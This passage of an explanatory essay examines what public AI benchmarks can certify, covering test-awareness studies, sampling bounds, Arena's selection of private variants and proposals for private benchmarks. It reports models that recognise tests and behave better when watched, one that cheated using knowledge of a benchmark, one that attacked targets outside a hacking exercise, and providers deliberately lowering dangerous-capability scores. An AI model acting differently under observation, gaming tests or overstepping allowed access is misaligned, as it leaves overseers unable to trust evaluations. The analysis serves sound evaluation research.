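BrowseComp is a public benchmark of how well models find information on the web. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's study of Claude Opus 4.6 on this benchmark as a case of a model cheating by exploiting its knowledge that the task is a test. In the model's revised system card, Anthropic reports 11 unintended solutions in a run where several agents worked together. After Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those 11 problems, the model still solved eight. In this case the score fell only slightly, from 86.81% to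 86.57%.

Li and colleagues measured whether models can tell that a test is under way. They collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked 12 models a few questions about each, such as whether the conversation served a practical purpose or an assessment. They calculated how often each model rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would give 50%, and the models ranged from 76% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 89% for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google was that company's best at it.

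Li and colleagues measured how well models answer the question when asked. They did not test whether models consider it unprompted or act on the answer. Their transcripts of real use came from public collections, which may differ from the traffic any one provider receives.

A model that sometimes fails to recognise a test still gives the auditor some evidence. Suppose a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, mistakes 10% of test queries for real ones, and answers 5% of apparently real queries harmfully. A test of 1,000 queries would then produce about five harmful answers. The auditor would learn that the model can cause harm, but would estimate the rate at 0.5%, a tenth of the true rate. As models get better at recognising tests, the estimate falls further below the true rate.

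Models also raise the possibility of a test without being asked, and developers measure how often by searching the models' written reasoning. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic saw the rate of such remarks rise from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. That October, Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic explained that the model had shown clear signs of recognising all three test scenarios, so the company did not trust its behaviour there to match its behaviour in real situations.

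Outside testers have reached similar conclusions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), citing an Anthropic report, mentions one that declined to issue an assessment for this reason. When Apollo tested GPT-6 Astra, it found remarks about being tested in 41.1% of samples, and in 50.6% when the model reasoned for as long as it could. Apollo said the low rates of misbehaviour it observed were therefore not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, meaning whether it reliably acts as its developers intend. OpenAI writes in the model's system card that tests in which a model reasons about how it will be graded can be treated much like contaminated ones.

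A model's written remarks reveal only part of its awareness of being tested. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 notes that this awareness is significant and "not always verbalized". *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activity of six models, with a success rate above 70% for each model on the measure that Li and colleagues used.

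### Does recognition change behaviour?

A model's internal activity can differ between tests and real use without affecting its behaviour, so researchers have tried to change whether a model believes it is being tested and observe what it does. According to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), Anthropic suppressed signs of test awareness inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in some cases this made the model more likely to misbehave when given a tempting opportunity. Other experiments have found effects of different sizes. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites Schoen and colleagues, who changed how often models acted covertly by adding or removing reasoning about tests, and Knecht and colleagues, who did much the same with openly available reasoning models and found small effects at most.

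A simple experiment on two recent Anthropic models suggests that the effect of telling a model it is being tested may change from one version to the next. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the models a programming task that allowed cheating, then added a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the sentence added, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs instead of 34%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used a single task and the sentence that had seemed most revealing in earlier work, and peralice calls the result very tentative. It also told the models about the test, which is different from having them work it out themselves.

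*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic's measurements for Claude Mythos 5.2 leave this effect unclear. A judge model linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of the test transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The system card gives little indication of whether those choices became safer or more harmful, or by how much, so a reader cannot correct the test results for the effect.

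In OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol across all the tasks. OpenAI tried to remove the influence of test awareness by excluding every task in which either model had written about being tested, and Astra then received 57% fewer flags. Written awareness therefore doesn't explain Astra's better result, but awareness that Astra didn't write down still might. OpenAI also found that Astra has more control than Sol over what appears in its reasoning.

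Recognition can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated network where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out using it. Astra often considered that the network might be simulated, sometimes for correct reasons. If it attacks only targets that it rightly believes are fake, these results are weak evidence of how it would behave on real networks. But the institute notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going beyond what they were allowed to do.

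## What can publicly known queries certify after all?

A provider that knows the queries can store acceptable answers to them and do as it likes on all other queries. This works only if the system has room for the answers, there are other queries it can treat differently, and the provider wants the result. If any of these conditions fails, a public test can still certify something.

### Models too small to store the answers

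Suppose an auditor draws n queries at random from the population that matters and publishes them all. The provider may study them for as long as it likes, but its system has to fit into a file of K bits. Only 2^K such files exist, so the provider has at most 2^K systems to choose from, and this set was fixed before the auditor drew any queries.

For any one system on the list, Hoeffding's inequality applies as usual. The chance that its score is at least t away from its true rate, p, is at most 2 · exp(−2nt²). By a rule called the union bound, the chance that this happens to at least one system is no greater than the sum of the separate chances:

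Pr( |score − p| ≥ t for some K-bit system ) ≤ 2^K · 2 · exp(−2nt²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to d and solving for t gives the margin:

t = √( (K ln 2 + ln(2/d)) / (2n) )

With probability at least 1 − d, this margin holds for all the systems on the list at once, so it holds for whichever one the provider picks, even if the provider picks it after reading the queries. The formula differs from the one for fresh queries only in the term K ln 2, which is added because the provider can see the test.

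With d = 0.05, a million queries and a limit of 10,000 bits, the margin is 5.9 points. Ten thousand bits is 1,250 bytes, or about 200 words of English. The formula also limits how small a cheating system can be. A system that scores 10 points above its true rate on a million queries must be at least 3.6 kilobytes long, unless the draw was unusually unlucky. This fits Godinot and colleagues' finding that simpler models leave less room for manipulation.

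For systems this small, a public query set has an advantage over fresh queries. One set covers every system of the permitted size, from every provider, so nobody has to count attempts or write new queries for each system. But the file must contain everything that could depend on the queries. A 1,250-byte program could fetch stored answers from the internet, so the auditor has to run it offline.

Large language models are far too big for this argument. A model with 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each takes up 112 billion bits. A margin of 5 points would then require about 15.5 trillion queries, roughly a billion times as many as MMLU contains.

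A large model can still qualify if only a small part of it could depend on the queries. Dwork and colleagues prove a general version of the argument in which the relevant bits are those an analyst has learned from the data, whatever the analyst then does with them. A provider could therefore commit to a model of any size before the queries are drawn and afterwards add only a patch of K bits, whose size would determine the margin. But a patch of one million 16-bit numbers would need about 2.2 billion queries for a margin of 5 points.

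Compression can also reduce K. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, used a bound of this kind to show that language models do more than memorise their training text. Their version doesn't require K to be set in advance, as long as the method of encoding models does not depend on the data. For a model that compresses to C bits, C ln 2 + 2 ln C replaces K ln 2 in the bound. When C is 10,000, C ln 2 is about 6,931 and 2 ln C adds only about 18.

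Lotfi and colleagues restricted training so that relatively few numbers could describe the finished model. For models with more than 800 million parameters, they obtained bounds better than random guessing, which earlier bounds for language models had not achieved. However, *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) notes that models compressed to obtain such bounds produced low-quality text. It extends the bounds to models with up to 70 billion parameters by counting individual tokens, instead of whole documents, as data.

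These results concern how well a model predicts the next token in text like its training data. Lotfi and colleagues used a training collection of more than 9 billion tokens, so n can be very large. An auditor with a few thousand benchmark questions cannot get a useful margin in the same way.

### Answers that prove themselves

Sometimes the auditor wants to certify an answer rather than the system that produced it. If anyone can check the answer directly, it does not matter who knew the question beforehand.

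The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, has been public since 1859. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the community that maintains Lean certified it the next day after several independent checks (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

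The proof would be just as correct if Anthropic had trained Claude on every paper about the Riemann hypothesis, or had run it a million times and kept the one attempt that worked. Lean verifies that the proof establishes the formal statement in the file. Mathematicians only have to check that this statement expresses the hypothesis, and they can do so without trusting Claude, Alpöge or Anthropic.

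The proof does not certify how reliably Claude solves other problems. A system that tried 1,000 open problems and solved one could produce the same announcement as a system that solved the only problem it tried. The proof also does not show how much of the work Claude did. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until Claude pulled ahead near the end. No model could have copied a known proof before the release, because none existed, but later models can repeat this one.

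Factoring challenges are a simpler case, in which someone publishes the product of two prime numbers and asks for the primes. If the number is 8,051 and the answer is 83 and 97, anyone can multiply the two to check the answer. Serious challenges use numbers with hundreds of digits, which are very hard to factor, but checking an answer still takes less than a second. Whoever sets the challenge usually knows the primes, though, and could leak them. So a correct answer shows that the provider had the factors, but not that its system can factor another number.

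If every answer comes with a reliable check, users may not need a certificate for the system. They can reject each wrong answer as it arrives, so an unreliable system only wastes their time. Few tasks allow this. A medical recommendation can't be checked the way a factorization can, by multiplying the factors. Even for computer programs, tests usually try only some of the possible inputs, and some of the tests in SWE-Bench Pro turned out to be too lenient, so a repair that passes may still be wrong.

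### When the test covers every input

The system that answers known queries from a table and hands all others to a second program can misbehave only on the others. If the test includes every possible input, the second program never runs. A table of correct answers is then a good product, even though the provider knew the test.

Some useful programs have few enough inputs to check every one. A function that takes one 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, and a computer that checks a million per second would finish in 72 minutes. For a function that takes two such numbers, the same computer would need about 585,000 years. Checking every input to a language model is even less feasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ prompts of just ten tokens.

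The auditor also has to treat everything that can affect the answer as part of the input. The Fiat 500X cut back its pollution control after a certain time, so a test of every speed and temperature would have missed the fault if each measurement lasted only a few minutes. A system's answers might similarly depend on the date, the customer's account or earlier messages. If the answers are partly random, one correct answer to each query is not enough. If the provider can change the system afterwards, the auditor also needs a commitment.

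A test that covers most of the actual use can give a partial guarantee. Let c be the share of real queries that the test includes, and s the share of those that the system answers acceptably, counting common queries more heavily than rare ones. Over all real queries, the rate of acceptable answers must then lie between

c · s and c · s + (1 − c).

Suppose a bank's assistant offers 200 fixed questions as buttons, along with a box for typing other questions, and customers use the buttons 97% of the time. If the assistant answers all 200 acceptably, at least 97% of its answers are acceptable, however it responds to typed questions. This guarantee would be useful for ordinary mistakes but poor for serious harms, because with a million questions a day, up to 30,000 answers could still be harmful.

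### Results against the provider's interest

A provider that knows a benchmark's queries can often arrange the result it wants, so a result it did not want is more informative. Courts sometimes reason similarly when they give extra weight to a statement that damages the person who made it, because people rarely lie to their own disadvantage.

In the earlier example of 1,000 good and 1,000 bad models, half of the bad providers tailor their models to the test. A model that passes then has only a 64% chance of being good. But a model that fails has a 90% chance of being bad, because 475 bad models fail and only 50 good ones do. Tailoring lets more bad models pass, but it doesn't make any good ones fail. Failure would become weak evidence only if almost all the bad providers tailored their models. If about 95% of them did, half of the failing models would be good ones that failed by chance.

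A public test can also put a ceiling on what a provider's models can do. Suppose the test has 1,000 random queries, and the provider submits whichever of its models scores highest. If that model scores 60%, any model the provider had finished before it saw the queries would have scored 60% or less. By a one-sided version of Hoeffding's inequality, the true rate of a particular one of these models is at most 63.9%, with the usual 5% chance of error. This ceiling holds only if the provider wants the highest possible score.

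Providers sometimes have reason to avoid high scores. A provider may have to delay a model or add expensive security if the model scores well on a test of dangerous knowledge, for example about biological weapons, so it probably did not arrange a high score on such a test. The model could still have memorised the published answers by accident, so the auditor should try some new questions before concluding that it can solve such problems in general. The provider may also have mixed motives, since a high score on a hacking test could bring restrictions but also attract customers who want to test their own security.

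A low score on the same test of dangerous capabilities is the result the provider wants, and it is easier to fake than a high score. The provider needs correct answers to raise a score, but can lower it just by recognising the questions and giving wrong answers or refusing to answer. Suppose a model can answer 800 of 1,000 public questions with four options each. By changing 550 correct answers to wrong ones, the provider can lower the score to 25%, the level expected from random guessing. The model could still use all its dangerous knowledge to answer other questions. A low score on a public test of dangerous capabilities therefore has the same weakness as a high score on a public test of safe behaviour.

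The auditor has to know what the provider wants. A provider can also exploit an auditor who trusts unwelcome results too readily, for example by deliberately failing a minor part of a test to make its passes elsewhere look honest. An unwelcome result is good evidence only if it harms the provider more than looking honest helps it.

### Why rankings can outlast scores

If nobody is trying to deceive the auditor, a public test can support comparisons between models even when the scores are wrong. Hardt argues in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks, because the order of models carries over to new data much better than their scores do.

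A simple formula shows how this can happen. Let a model's score be

score = true rate + bias + chance

where the bias includes the difficulty of the particular questions and any advantage from knowing the test. If the bias is 10 points for every model, all the scores are 10 points too high, but the differences between them are correct. Subtracting one score from another removes the bias. If one model has a bias of 10 points and another has none, the worse model may come first.

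Image recognition came close to the favourable case. Besides the new ImageNet test images described earlier, researchers built ImageNot, a data set meant to be as different as possible from ImageNet except in its size and number of categories. They took its images from the web solely because the surrounding captions matched a category, whereas people had carefully selected the images for ImageNet. They trained the leading model designs from scratch on the new data. According to *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a page by Hardt's department, the designs' ranking and their relative improvements over earlier designs were exactly the same as on ImageNet.

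Every design in that comparison learned from the same training images. Language models learn from different data, so Hardt compares them to students who have prepared to different degrees for the same exam. The biases no longer cancel, and the ranking may reflect preparation more than ability.

Many language benchmarks also combine several tasks into one ranking, and Hardt points out that adding weak models can then change the order at the top. Suppose model X beats model Y on two tasks and loses to it on a third, and the leaderboard averages their ranks. X has an average rank of 1.33 and Y has 1.67, so X leads. Now suppose two more models join that are worse than both on the first two tasks but fall between Y and X on the third. X drops from second to fourth on that task, its average becomes 2, and Y takes the lead, although neither X nor Y has changed.

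### Giving every model the same preparation

To correct for unequal preparation, Hardt proposes training every model on the same practice material before testing it. The idea comes from Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They distinguish training on the test data, which everyone agrees is wrong, from "training on the test task", which they consider acceptable or at least unavoidable. A provider trains on the test task if it adds practice questions in a benchmark's format to its training data, or tries several data mixtures and keeps the one that gives the best benchmark scores.

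"Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence" compares 56 language models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. For the same estimated amount of training computation, models trained after November 2023 scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones. The researchers then gave every model the same additional training, using about 100,000 practice questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage fell to 0.5 points on each benchmark, which was not statistically significant.

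To test whether practice could have produced the original gap, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave the additional training only to some of the older models. Those models scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 higher on GSM8K than copies without it, a lead similar to that of the newer models. When both groups then received the additional training, the difference fell to 0.6 points.

Another experiment kept the questions the same but changed their format. ARC-Challenge, a science test, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, usually score a model by which of four possible answers it gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. The newer models had no significant advantage in this format. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues instead listed the four answers and asked the models to choose one, as MMLU does, the newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC-Challenge and 11.4 on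 HellaSwag. They concluded that the newer models were probably better at multiple-choice tests in general, and had not simply memorised the questions in MMLU.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried equal preparation on a larger scale. They trained each of 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks, producing 1,464 adapted models. They then used Kendall's tau to measure how well the rankings from different benchmarks agreed. Tau is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and averages 0 if they are unrelated.

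| Comparison | Tau without preparation | Tau with equal preparation |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of benchmarks, average | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| NQ-Open, a question-answering test, with the others | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| Benchmarks with prediction of new text | 0.48 | 0.74 |

If there are no ties, a tau of 0.52 means that two benchmarks order 76% of the pairs of models the same way, and a tau of 0.76 means 88%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The last row compares the benchmarks with a measure of how well the models predict text from 2025. Every model in the study was released before then, so none could have seen this text in its original training. This comparison is therefore good evidence that equal preparation reveals more than familiarity with particular tests.

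The method has practical limits. Zhang and colleagues excluded models with more than 14 billion parameters because of the computing required. They also needed at least 1,000 training examples for each benchmark, and many newer benchmarks have none. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) offers a variant that needs no separate training set. It adapts models by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. The variant also made the rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, another mathematics benchmark, more consistent. Both methods still require access to train the model, which some commercial providers do not readily allow.

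Equal preparation works because practice has diminishing returns. A model that has already done thousands of multiple-choice questions gains little from more, so the others catch up. But a provider that has stored the answers to the test itself keeps its advantage, because the practice material does not give the other models those answers. Additional training may not remove the stored answers either. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues described earlier, much of the score increase from contamination survived further training. A dishonest provider that runs the preparation on its own computers can also skip the training and return whatever answers it likes.

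Even with an honest provider, the results describe an adapted copy rather than the model customers use. Zhang and colleagues say their method measures a model's potential, and that direct tests are still needed to show whether the model is ready for use. A customer choosing a model to adapt may care most about potential, but an auditor has to certify how often the model in service gives acceptable answers, and the best of 61 models may still fall below the required rate.

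## What may leaderboards and certificates claim?

Choosing the best of 61 models and approving one of them for use are different decisions that rest on different claims. A developer may claim that its model scored higher than a rival on a particular query set, that it is better at the task, or that it is safe or fit for a given use. Readers easily infer the second and third claims from the first, but those two need much more evidence.

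### From a score to a claim

A developer needs only an accurate record of both runs, including the exact model versions, queries, settings and scoring rule, to claim that one model scored higher than another. The claim is true even if the developer knew every query, just as Volkswagen's cars did meet the emissions limit in laboratory tests.

To claim that a model is better at the task, the developer also has to show that the queries represent the task, that neither model had an advantage in preparing for them, and that the lead is larger than chance would explain. If two models score 90% and 88% on separate samples of 1,000 fresh queries, the standard error of the difference is 1.4 points, so the lead could easily be luck. The scoring rule must also reward good work. In September 2026, Arena, a website that ranks AI models, corrected a rule that didn't. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*,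 its "Steerability" score had measured only whether a model fixed a mistake right after a user corrected it, so a model that made no mistakes earned no credit, while one that made many had more chances to pass.

A claim that a model is safe or fit for use needs a limit for each kind of harm, queries that resemble the intended use, and other evidence for harms too rare to appear in a test. Being safer than a rival is not enough. In April 2026, Meta reported that its new model, Muse Spark, had refused 98% of potentially dangerous requests on a benchmark about biological weapons. But Kahn (2026) reports in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* that Apollo Research found the model recognised tests more often than any other it had observed. Meta found early evidence that this might affect behaviour on a small subset of alignment tests, and released the model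 anyway. The 98% figure therefore supports a claim about how the model scored on the benchmark, but doesn't establish that the model is safe.

In the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from government AI evaluators, defining a test's objectives is the first topic after the introduction. An auditor who decides beforehand which claim the test should support is less likely to overstate the result.

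### The Llama 4 that few people could use

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, lets anyone type a prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous answers. A statistical model then turns the votes into ratings. On the scale it uses, a model with rating A beats one with rating B with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the votes. Users keep writing new prompts, which protects Arena from stored answers far better than a public query set would. It does not guarantee that the model in the ranking is the one people can use.

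When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised an Arena rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of its Maverick model (quoted in Willison, 2025). That version ranked second. A week later, the standard version ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), which cautions that many score differences between models are marginal. Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's comparisons, in which it gave long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

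Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained on test sets and blamed uneven quality on early technical problems. The denial may well be true, because a provider can learn that voters like long, cheerful answers without knowing any prompts. But Kahn reports that Meta later admitted using specialised, unreleased versions to raise its benchmark scores. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said in an interview that the results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks (The Decoder, *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*).

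Meta's statement about the rating was accurate and included the word "experimental," though readers could miss it. The mistake was applying the rating to the model the public could download. A commitment to the tested model, of the kind described earlier, would have let users check whether they had that model.

### The best of 27 equal models

Three weeks later, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 variants on Arena before releasing Llama 4, plus 16 on Arena's separate leaderboard for images. Arena let a provider test several variants under code names and publish only the rating of the one it released. The study covered two million comparisons between 243 models from 42 providers. The paper discloses that many of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

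Publishing only the best result raises the score even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose each of the 27 measured ratings equals the same true rating plus independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The best one is less than zσ above the true rating only if all 27 are, which has probability

Φ(z)²⁷

where Φ(z) is the probability that a single standard normal value is below z. For z = 1.95, Φ(z) is 0.974, and 0.974²⁷ is about one half. The best rating is therefore as likely as not to be at least 1.95 standard deviations too high. Its average excess is

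σ · ∫ 27 · z · φ(z) · Φ(z)²⁶ dz ≈ 2.0σ

where φ is the normal density and the integral runs over all values of z. A provider that tests 27 equal variants and publishes the best can thus expect a rating two standard deviations above the truth.

How many points this is worth depends on the number of votes. Against an evenly matched opponent, the standard error of the share of votes won is 0.5/√n for n votes. One rating point changes the chance of winning by about 0.00144, so the standard error of the rating is about 347/√n points. (This ignores ties and uncertainty about the opponents' ratings.)

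| Equal variants tested | Expected excess | With 1,000 votes each | With 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00σ | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25σ | 25 points | 14 points |

Singh and colleagues submitted the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, to the real leaderboard twice under different names. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 38 points apart with nine models between them.

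### Arena's reply

Arena answered that the gap between the two identical copies' ratings is ordinary noise, because the intervals around them overlap. This is correct, since each interval extends about 20 points in either direction. But it does not answer the complaint, because a provider that publishes only its best result benefits from that noise.

Arena also objected to a simulation in the paper that suggested gains of 100 points or more, saying that the researchers had chosen the spread between variants arbitrarily. The paper's own figures support this objection. In one passage, 10 variants gain about 100 points, and in another, 20 variants gain about 50. If the ratings are normally distributed, the standard deviation is 65 points in the first case and 27 in the second. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table.

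According to Arena, even this gain disappears as new votes arrive. How quickly depends on whether Arena keeps the old votes. If it pools them with the new ones, the gain shrinks in proportion to the old votes' share of the total. A 13-point gain from 3,000 votes would still be about 8 points after 2,000 more. If Arena discards the old votes, the gain disappears at once, but the rating is less precise until enough new votes arrive.

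New votes remove only the part of the gain that came from luck. If voters really prefer one of the 27 variants, choosing it also raises the true rating, and that gain lasts. Arena considers this a benefit, because a good benchmark should help people find the best model. That defence is reasonable if voters reward useful answers, but if they reward emoticons, the provider has tailored its model to the voters and the higher rating is not evidence of greater ability.

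Singh and colleagues also studied what providers can learn from the votes and prompts they receive, and estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data. When they increased the share of Arena data in a model's additional training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena replied that the experiment does not measure a gain in Arena ratings, because ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions whose answers are judged by a language model. The result still shows that training on the right kind of prompt can raise a score without much effect on other abilities.

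The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic laboratories and concluded that only some providers knew they could submit several variants. Arena said that all providers have the same rights, that it published its policy in March 2024, and that Cohere itself tested more unreleased models that year than OpenAI or xAI. Equal access would make the ranking fairer, but each published rating would still be too high.

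### Arena's rules in late 2026

Arena has since tightened its rules, but it still allows selection. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the policy in force in late October 2026, lets a provider test several unreleased variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a variant during testing. A provider cannot stop the testing of a model that is already public. Arena's *FAQ* confirms that only the released variant goes on the public leaderboard. Arena has therefore not adopted Singh and colleagues' main recommendation, to publish every result permanently.

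A variant tested before release now has a "preliminary" rating until it has collected enough new votes. LMArena previously applied this label only if a provider had tested more than 10 variants at once, and kept it until 2,000 new votes had arrived. The current rule covers any number of variants but doesn't specify how many new votes are needed. Arena can also exclude old votes altogether. In July 2026, it recalculated Claude Fable 5's ratings on four leaderboards using only votes from that month onwards.

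To address the Llama 4 problem, Arena requires a provider that wants a rating published before a model's full release to confirm in writing that it will release the identical model within two weeks. Arena removes the model if the tested and released versions differ. This makes an honest misunderstanding less likely, but a written promise is weaker than a fingerprint of the weights. The April 2026 version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* still let providers choose a system prompt (hidden instructions added to every conversation) for a public model. The October policy omits the sentence allowing this.

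A leaderboard that permits private tests can still make an accurate claim if it publishes the number of variants tested next to the rating. Readers could then estimate the excess with a calculation like the one above. For example, a buyer could learn much more from "1417, best of 27 variants, no votes since release" than from "1417".

On 8 October 2026, Arena also introduced an Alignment Index, which ranks models by failures in real agent sessions, such as taking unauthorised actions and falsely reporting that a task is complete. Real sessions are closer to actual use than invented test questions are. But a high rank supports only the claim that Arena detected fewer of these failures in its users' sessions with that model than with others. It does not show that the model is safe in a bank, where the tasks and the consequences of a mistake are different.

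### Who should keep the secret?

If providers should not know the queries, someone else has to be trusted to keep them. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, propose keeping a benchmark's content private and making its design public. The content is the questions, the correct answers, the rule for judging a reply and the method of combining results into a score. The design is the ability the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. For example, the publisher of the SAT, an American college admission test, keeps the questions secret but releases studies of how well the scores predict college grades.

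Truong and colleagues draw part of their argument from economics. If a company knows exactly how a regulator will weigh two measures, it can concentrate on whichever is cheaper to improve. They describe a model by Ederer and colleagues in which the regulator announces two possible sets of weights and chooses between them at random, so a cautious company has to work on both measures. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that such results depend on the assumptions, and that openness can be better if companies respond by making real improvements.

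Of the existing tests they compare, NIST's face recognition tests come closest to their ideal. NIST keeps its images secret, often even after a test is over, and runs all vendors' algorithms on the same data. It publishes its protocols and detailed reports, including analyses of errors across demographic groups. It also has no commercial stake in the results. Vendors submit their algorithms to NIST, so the images do not have to pass through the vendors' systems. Testing a chatbot that runs only on its developer's computers, by contrast, requires sending the test queries to the developer.

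SEAL, a set of leaderboards from the company Scale AI, also uses unpublished questions and excludes models that may have seen them. But Scale AI also sells AI developers training data, which may resemble its tests. Truong and colleagues take this concern from Bansal and Maini's *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) and add that the same people may write training examples and judge models, which could favour models that share their habits. The conflict became more direct in June 2025, when Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale AI and hired Scale AI's chief executive to lead Meta's AI work.

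HELM, a Stanford project, publishes almost all its prompts, model answers and scoring programs. This lets anyone repeat a test or look for mistakes, but also train on the questions. HELM can therefore support a well-documented claim about a score, but not a certificate for a provider that may have tailored its model to the questions.

Arena's finances raise the same question as Scale AI's. Its annualised revenue reached $100 million in June 2026, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). It earns this money by selling detailed evaluations to businesses and to the developers it ranks. There is no evidence that customers get better ratings. But a customer may learn more than a rival about what voters like, and Arena could lose income by adopting rules that its largest customers oppose.

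Secrecy also makes results harder to reproduce. When the questions are hidden, nobody outside the testing organisation can find errors in the answer key or check that a favoured client did not receive easier questions. Some researchers therefore want everything published, with new questions added constantly to limit contamination. Truong and colleagues reply that publishing the test's design allows enough scrutiny, but this would not have revealed the errors in FrontierMath's private problems.

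An auditor could reduce both problems by publishing a fingerprint of the queries, the answer key and the scoring rule before the test. After retiring the queries, it would publish all three in full, so that anyone could check the score and confirm that nothing had changed. If the queries were fresh, the auditor would lose little by publishing them, because it could not safely reuse them anyway. The fingerprint would not reveal whether the auditor had leaked the queries to a client beforehand, so the auditor's independence from the provider would still matter.

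Truong and colleagues would also hide the scoring thresholds, which the sampling bound does not require. If the auditor draws fresh queries after the provider has committed to a model, the bound holds even when everyone knows how the auditor will judge the answers. Publishing the rule also lets people object if it rewards the wrong thing.

### An audit trail for every leaderboard

Many leaderboards will keep using public questions. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes a minimum standard for them: "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Ganhotra imagines an engineering director who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation and reorganises a team around the model. The director does not know that OpenAI has stopped using the benchmark, or that some of its tests require details missing from the task descriptions.

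Ganhotra's audit trail would travel with the score and contain:

- the results of a manual review of the questions, including what the reviewers removed;
- any requirements that the tests impose without stating them;
- the steps taken to limit leaks, and the uncertainty that remains;
- a separate score on any part of the benchmark known to be cleaner.

Developers already know much of this. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it added a note about evidence of memorisation to the model's SWE-Bench Pro score, and Anthropic included a similar footnote when it announced Claude Opus 4.7. Both companies still presented the scores. When OpenAI withdrew its support for the two benchmarks, it published its conclusions but not its verdict on each task, so others cannot recalculate old scores with the faulty tasks removed.

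Ganhotra would apply the same standard to companies' internal benchmarks. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", compared with 68.5% for its predecessor. The company didn't disclose what was in the test or give results for competitors' models. OpenAI wrote the questions and ran the test itself, and although the score may be accurate, nobody else can check it.

An audit trail would help most with honest mistakes. Buyers could learn that a test was faulty, and researchers could recalculate the score. The trail cannot turn a public benchmark into a certificate, because leak checks often miss contamination that a provider wants to hide. A leaderboard like Arena's would also need to include the number of private attempts in the trail.

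### How to read AILuminate's grades

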